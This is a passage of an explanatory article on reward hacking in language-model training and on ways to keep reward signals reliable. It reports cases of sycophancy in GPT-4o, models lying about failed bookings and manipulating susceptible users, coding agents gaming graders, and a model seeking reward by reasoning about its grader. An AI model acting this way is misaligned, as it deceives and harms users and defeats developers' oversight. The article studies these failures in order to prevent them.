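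This kind of avoidance can also make a quality measure look better. Suppose Composer receives 70 easy requests, on which 90% of its edits stay in the code, and 30 risky ones, on which 40% do. If it attempts all of them, 75 of its 100 edits survive. If it avoids the risky ones, 63 of 70 survive. The survival rate per edit rises from 75% to 90%, but users get 12 fewer useful edits, and the rate per request falls from 75% to 63%. Cursor hasn't said whether its A/B result on lasting edits is measured per edit or per request.

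### What Meta gained and lost by training on hearts

Han and colleagues measured the effect of giving users' approval more weight in a chatbot's training. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with their reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. For each prompt, the model generated four answers, and training used the one with the best score.

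Meta then randomly assigned users of its chatbot to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
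| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues write in the introduction that training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable.

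The version trained more aggressively on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. This was a reward hack, because a message with "bye" in the training data was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became more cheerful in tone. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

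Hearts are rare, so these percentages represent few clicks. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million messages and the aggressive version about 1,280. The roughly 280 additional hearts came with a change that affected many conversations, since at the rates in the table, a million messages from the aggressive version would contain nearly 21,000 more goodbyes.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the heart model could predict A/B results before a release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they found a correlation of 0.95 between the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts and the live heart rate. They propose using the score, alongside other checks, to block versions that users would like less. None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. A version that has been may have learned to raise the score in ways that don't please users, so the correlation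 could be weaker for the versions Meta would most need to check.

Using a lower weight limited the problem in this study. For later work, the paper suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the answer a high score. The model would then be rewarded for saying goodbye at the natural end of a conversation, but not in the middle of one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

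OpenAI had a more serious version of the same problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, its main chatbot model at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice.

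According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company develops and tests many small changes separately, then combines them into a single model. The update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

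Each change had looked good individually. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and that two changes each shift the difference by 0.12 towards flattery. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.08 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher and training starts to make flattery more common, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

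The combined model also did well in OpenAI's general tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs up and down, direct preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Because thumbs ratings were now part of the reward, the test partly measured what training had increased. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users.

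OpenAI has experienced staff spend time with each new version before release, and some of them said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers than to these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

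In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later post, it said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, treating problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release, and sometimes letting volunteers try a version first. It also committed to blocking releases based on human impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

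This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which called its explanation an early assessment. Its post includes no experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

### Models that treat susceptible users differently

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour towards many kinds of people, which helped OpenAI notice the change within days. A model could also learn to behave badly only with the users who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

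The researchers mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. After each round, the researchers used the best and worst conversations as examples of what to do and what to avoid, then collected new conversations with the updated model. The four settings were conversations resembling therapy, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

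When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but the users couldn't see this. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

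In a further experiment in the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues included only a small share of susceptible users, whose background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users appeared independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

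The average rating across all users gives little sign that a model is harming a small group of them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement, rating it 9 out of 10 and honest advice 4, while the rest rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 2. Giving everyone honest advice gets an average rating of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92. Giving everyone encouragement gets only 2.14, so a model that had to treat all users alike would get higher ratings for honest advice. A model that can tell the groups apart can get 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02. The average rises by only 0.10, but every susceptible user now receives harmful advice. Using paid raters usually avoids this problem because the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

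Common safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched those of the original.

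The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. They gave consistent feedback, and their backgrounds contained clear clues about who was susceptible, although the result also held when the researchers didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. Real feedback is much sparser. If 2% of a chatbot's messages go to susceptible users and people rate one message in a thousand, a million messages would provide only 20 ratings from that group. At the same rates, a service that handles a billion messages would still collect 20,000. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it happens in products.

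Later evidence from real use makes the underlying incentive more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant could disempower users in ways they would regret. Such conversations were relatively rare, but users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The paper notes that people may simply want to defer to an assistant, but training on these ratings would reward the behaviour either way.

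### Do real users make reward hacks harder to get away with?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere between data collection and the final reward. But they claim that hacks are less likely to go unpunished, because real users want their work done and will react badly to a model that cheats, whereas in a simulation the model gets a higher score.

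Some of Composer 2.5's hacks support the claim. For its simulated training, Cursor removed features from working software and asked the model to rebuild them. In one case, the model found an old cache file and recovered part of the deleted code's definition from it. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. These tricks worked because the model was rebuilding code that had already existed. When a user requests a new feature, there is no original for the model to find, and the user can run the result to see whether it works.

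Composer's two live hacks are weaker support. Users experienced the broken tool calls and unnecessary questions, yet the reward still favoured both. Users' displeasure can correct a model only if the reward includes it, but Cursor discarded the evidence about the tool calls and left the evidence about the questions out of the reward calculation. It discovered the problem with questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

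Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But that condition is hard to meet. If a user keeps an edit with a hidden security flaw, the edit still counts as a success. The simulated users in the booking experiment made the same mistake when they rewarded the model for bookings that didn't exist.

Sometimes users can see what the model is doing and like it. Many people enjoyed GPT-4o's agreement, and their thumbs up helped to justify the release. In such cases real users are part of the problem, and training on more of them would only strengthen the signal in favour of the behaviour. Cursor's claim is therefore most convincing for code that fails quickly and visibly, and much less convincing for personal advice, where a person may feel better immediately and discover the harm months later.

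### Short-term approval and long-term benefit

A live loop favours signals that arrive quickly. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days. If an edit causes a serious fault after a month, the company would have to trace it to a version it replaced long ago, and the rewards from that session would already have shaped every later version.

Companies can try to choose quick signals that predict slower ones. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay active in their second week. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder to model than reactions to a single message. They also acknowledge that repeated goodbyes might please users now and affect their engagement later. They report A/B results for hearts, but not whether users of the more cheerful versions came back more often.

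Retention is an imperfect measure of benefit. People return to a chatbot because it helps them, but also because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has a similar problem, since someone can remain satisfied with advice that has harmed them.

A company could instead ask a random sample of users, a month later, whether the advice worked or the code still runs. The answers would arrive too late to serve as rewards in a five-hour cycle, but the company could use them to check whether thumbs, hearts and surviving edits correlate with good outcomes, and lower the weight of any signal that doesn't.

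## Keeping the reward signal reliable

A signal that correlates well with good outcomes can still make a bad reward, because the company measures the correlation on answers the model already gives. Training then makes other answers more common, especially those the grader overrates.

Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 5 and is usually about right, but gives a 10 to one worthless answer in a thousand because it contains an odd phrase. In a random sample, the error adds only 0.01 to the average score, so the reward model would pass almost any accuracy test. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and only the one with the highest score is kept. With 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and whenever the phrase appears, a worthless answer is chosen. RL also favors high-scoring answers, but does so more gradually.

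### The over-optimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this pressure can go before quality falls. They needed far more judgements than they could buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

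They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. In best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives d ≈ 1.4 for the best of 16 answers and d ≈ 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The gold score followed the curve

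$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here a is the rate at which quality improves at first, and b is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, true quality is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where optimization has produced no net gain. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the decline.

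These constants make the arithmetic easy but aren't realistic for best-of-n, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. For RL, the best-fitting curve was d(a − b ln d). RL also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

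Larger reward models and more data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

Ordinary random error can't explain why quality eventually falls. If the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent, bell-shaped noise Z, and X is bell-shaped too, the share of any gain in score that is real is

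$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is typically only one point above average in quality, but higher scores still mean better answers. Quality falls as scores rise only if the errors are of another kind, such as rare large overestimates or a systematic bias toward something that raters don't want.

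### What later studies confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao fitted to overoptimization in RL also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

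Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Take M = 100,000 and p = 0.01. The logarithm is then 7.6, and letting the policy move further than K = 7.6 can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data allows another 2.3 units of divergence but raises the limit by only 14%. Nobody knows p for a real product, so the formula is more useful for showing how slowly the safe distance grows than for setting it.

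Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm fitted the peak gains well, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and used no human labels.

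A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test, but the immediate judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

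For example, training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But the policy that learned from this judge peaked at an Elo rating (based on wins and losses) of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542 by that step. The policy that learned from the immediate judge peaked at 961. Partly trained reasoning judges also sometimes worked better as graders than the fully trained, more accurate ones.

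These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two types of judge were also trained differently. The gold model was also an immediate judge, so it may share some of the other immediate judges' preferences. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Increasing the judge's size did help, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward model's accuracy score may not predict how useful it is in RL. Models that grade each step of a solution are often good at picking the best of several finished answers, but training a policy against them can lead to severe reward hacking.

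### Testing the grader

The most direct check is to compare the reward model's scores with human labels it wasn't trained on. The labeled answers should come from the current policy and include its highest-scoring ones, where over-optimization appears first. If the reward model scores a new checkpoint one point higher than the old one, but raters prefer the new checkpoint's answers only half the time, the higher score doesn't reflect a real improvement.

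Checking verdicts against labels alone can miss a judge that is right for the wrong reason, like the one in the French Revolution example. Wang and colleagues gave judges an extra reward when the main points of their critique matched those of a human critique. This also made the judges' verdicts more accurate. The human critiques were needed because GPT-5 mini was much less accurate at assessing critiques without them. In 49 hand-checked cases, it was right 49% of the time when it assessed a critique directly and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human's.

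Adversarial test sets contain answers that somebody has designed to fool the grader. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort exploits into four levels, which can serve as a checklist:

- surface features, such as length, flattery and formatting
- shortcuts in the work itself, such as invented reasoning that ends in the right answer
- manipulation of the judge
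- tampering with the tests, tools or logs

To test whether surface features sway the reward, a developer can pad a wrong answer with confident detail and check that it still ranks below a short correct one. Some checks can run during training. For example, Raychev's judges read every pair of stories in both orders, and the software discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. These tests cover only tricks that somebody has thought of, and a developer who trains on the test examples needs new ones for the next test.

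For programming tasks, developers can hide some of the tests from the model. A model that sees every test can write code that returns the expected outputs and does nothing else. If 95% of its solutions pass the visible tests but only 70% pass the hidden ones, the gap suggests that it is fitting its code to the visible tests. If the hidden tests determine the reward, the model still learns something about them over thousands of tasks, so it makes sense to keep another set that never affects training.

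Developers can penalize an exploit once they know about it, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls, but the penalty applies only to the cases a detector catches. If the detector catches cheating that edits the test file but misses cheating that edits a settings file, the first earns −1 while the second still earns +1. Training then replaces the first kind of cheating with the second. Penalties based on a monitor's output carry the same risk.

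Auditing the training environments can remove some exploits before the model finds them. An auditor can submit a correct solution, an empty one and a few known cheats, and check that only the correct solution earns full reward. The audit also needs to cover leftover files and any text that describes the grading. Composer 2.5, for example, recovered deleted code from a cache. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a late training checkpoint answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, in a prompt containing a stray block of data that indicated a grader rewarded even ones.

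### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the rest. A developer can average their scores, or take the lowest score so that an answer does well only if all of them approve. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-r_j/\beta}\right)$$

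Here r₁ to r_J are the scores of the J models, and β sets how cautious the result is. If three models score an answer 4, 4 and 1, a very large β gives the average, 3, a very small β gives the minimum, 1, and β = 1 gives about 2.0. Another common rule, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average, approximates the same formula.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as the number of fully independent judges that a panel is worth:

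$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. They estimated that one panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and random noise in that judge looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

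Comparing the judges' scores also does not reveal errors that the whole panel shares. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, their scores agree just as they would if those answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell the two cases apart. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that a program can check.

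The measured benefit was modest. In a test on school mathematics problems, each panel chose among 32 answers from a weak model. Moving from one judge to five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The average of all five judges chose correctly on 10% of problems, while a perfect judge would have done so on about 37%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average. The panel also reduced how much scores overstated quality, and it was more useful for this than for finding better answers.

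### Refreshing the reward model

A reward model learns from answers that an older policy generated. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data, so developers periodically collect new comparisons and retrain it.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of reward model retraining, using a small policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model in place of raters. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and a new reward model trained on those comparisons. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third.

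Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than training it only on the latest ones or on a fixed-size sample. A reward model trained only on the latest answers can stop giving low scores to earlier bad ones, so the policy can return to an old trick. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but lost earlier progress, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. A live loop like Cursor's always continues from the previous checkpoint, which is a reason to catch problems early. The policy in the experiment was tiny by current standards, though.

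Developers can also reuse old labels when they retrain the reward model. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each old answer by how much more likely the current policy is to give it than the old policy was. An answer that has become three times as likely counts three times as much. This needs no new ratings, but it can't help with answers that the old policy never produced.

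### Combining several rewards

Most training uses several rewards at once, for instance for correctness, length and style. If the advantage is calculated from their sum, the reward that varies most can leave the others with little effect.

Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0 for correctness, and 0, 10, 0 and 10 for style. The totals are 1, 10, 0 and 10, with a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 5.5.

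| Rollout | Correctness | Style | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 | +0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | +0.86 | +0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 | −1.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | +0.86 | +0.37 |

When advantages are calculated from the total reward, the only correct rollout gets a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Style outweighs correctness here only because its reward uses larger numbers. The last column shows the alternative from NVIDIA's *GDPO* paper (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). *GDPO* calculates an advantage for each reward separately, adds these together and then rescales the result across the whole batch. This gives the correct rollout the highest advantage.

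Adding rewards before normalizing them also hides differences, even when the rewards use the same scale. With two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages (−0.71 and +0.71) as totals of 0 and 2, although the better rollout passed one check in the first case and two in the second. Normalizing each reward separately before adding doubles the advantages in the second case.

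In their tests on competition mathematics, separate advantages raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3% for one with 4 billion. When they only left out the division by the standard deviation, as Cursor does, a model trained on a tool-calling task learned to make correct calls but not to follow the required format. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar result. Accuracy peaked early and then gradually declined when the software added the rewards together, but stayed at its peak when the software scaled each reward separately.

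Scaling each reward separately gives every reward the same influence, however little it varies, so a tiny style penalty can count as much as a real failure. It also cancels any weights applied beforehand, so developers have to apply them after scaling.

The same cancellation can silently disable a safeguard. Raychev and colleagues gave their reasoning judges a bonus for reaching the same verdict whichever story came first. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, changing rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 into 2, 0, 0 and 0. Both sets of rewards give the same advantages after division by the standard deviation, so the bonus had practically no effect on training, even though the software still recorded it as part of the reward.

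Weighting rewards often fails when one is much easier to earn than another. A model may learn to write short answers long before it learns to solve hard problems, and Liu and colleagues found that even a large weight on correctness didn't always shift the model toward it. Making the easy reward conditional worked better, so that a short answer gets the length reward only if it is also correct. Han and colleagues similarly propose rewarding predicted hearts only for helpful answers.

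### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also cause problems outside the situations it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of its models came to often mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming, since one "little goblin" in an answer does no harm.

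Mentions of creatures such as goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", was instructed to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the habit from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

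The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Staff used Codex, the company's programming agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

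That left the mentions outside Nerdy, a third of the total, still to be explained. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked the words through training with and without those instructions, and they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The model had apparently learned from the Nerdy reward to use the words more often in general.

OpenAI trains later models partly on examples that earlier models wrote. After the reward made creature words more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts became examples for the next model to imitate, making it more likely to use the words even without the reward. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A further search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

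OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data containing them. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress these mentions.

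The audit compared answers to the same tasks, so it gives strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, because OpenAI hasn't reported training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappear, and it gives no figure for how much of the habit came from reused rollouts. The comparison also works only once somebody has a word to search for. Users and staff noticed this word because it was funny, but a habit such as slightly overstating certainty would be much harder to spot.

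### Measuring whether a model aims at the grader

The Nerdy reward could have had this effect even if the model knew nothing about how OpenAI graded it. A more capable model may form beliefs about its grader and act on them, which Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call *reward-seeking*. This differs from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

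Models don't always write down such beliefs, so Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs and measured the effect on behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated operations in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. The measure is

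$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where f is the feature (here, list comprehensions), G is what the grader rewards and D is what the developer prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap. Setting the two against each other matters, because a model that merely learned from the articles that comprehensions are popular would otherwise look like a reward-seeker.

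The researchers applied this to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap grew over the course of the run, while the model's responses to other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the job. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty than the early checkpoint's did.

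To validate the measure, they used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second, weaker reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less. Because even the unmodified model had a 33-point gap, comparing checkpoints is probably more informative than relying on any single value. The o3 results come from a run without safety training, so they don't show how a released model would behave.

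Højmark and colleagues report related evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. The model doesn't necessarily act on this awareness, but a reward-seeking model could do well on every behavioural test in this section as long as it believed it was being graded. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend measuring reward-seeking in checkpoints during training rather than waiting until after deployment.

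## Limits on how far the model may move, and explicit safety constraints

Even a well-tested grader has undiscovered errors, so developers also constrain how training can increase reward. They can keep the policy close to an earlier model, or measure harm separately and limit it directly.

### A price on distance

The usual way to keep the policy close is to subtract a charge for distance from the reward. Training then maximizes

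$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and β is the penalty per unit of KL divergence. The reference model π_ref is usually the policy before RL began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that software often estimates the penalty token by token, from the difference between the log-probabilities under the two models. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

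The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 0.5, A's weight stays at 0.9 and B's becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, so B's probability rises from 10% to 45%. At β = 0.1, B's weight becomes 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and its probability exceeds 99.9%. These are the end points of training, and a real run may stop well before them.

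The formula has the same effect whether a reward is mistaken or deserved. If the reward model gives a 10 to one worthless answer in a thousand and 2.5 to all the others, then at β = 1 the worthless answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 64%. At β = 2 it rises only to 4%, but deserved rewards also have less effect. When an answer deserves one more point than its rivals, its probability relative to theirs grows by a factor of only 1.6, instead of 2.7 at β = 1.

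A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. If the reference model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and that answer gets a reward of 0 while the safe one gets 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 still gives the harmful answer 1.5% of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) argues more generally that once a run with a KL penalty is close to its optimum, making bad outputs rarer must lower the total score.

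Developers can let software adjust β. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, the method in the first paper to apply RL from human feedback to language models raised or lowered β to reach a target KL divergence. For example, if the target was 6 and the measured value was 9, the divergence was 50% over the target. The method capped this error at 20% and multiplied it by 0.1, so β rose by 2% at that step. Most developers who still use a penalty have since gone back to a small, fixed β.

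### Clipping each update

Clipping limits how much the policy gains from changing between one batch of rollouts and the next. It comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older RL method, and GRPO uses it too. For each token, software divides the current probability by the probability when the rollout was sampled. With this ratio ρ and advantage A, training maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

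With ε = 0.1, if a token starts at a probability of 0.20 and has a positive advantage, the clipped objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.22. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases below 0.18. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the objective preserves the gradient so that training can correct it. Updates for other tokens can still move this token's probability past the limit, because all tokens depend on the same weights.

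Clipping also doesn't limit how far the model moves in total, because each batch starts from the new probabilities. A token whose probability starts at 0.1% and rises by a tenth of its current value with each batch reaches nearly 12% after 50 batches. A KL penalty has a similar weakness if the developer replaces the reference model with each new checkpoint. For small moves, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so ten equal moves in the same direction that each measure 0.01 produce a total divergence of about 1, not 0.1. A live training loop that replaces its reference every few hours could therefore drift a long way without incurring a large penalty.

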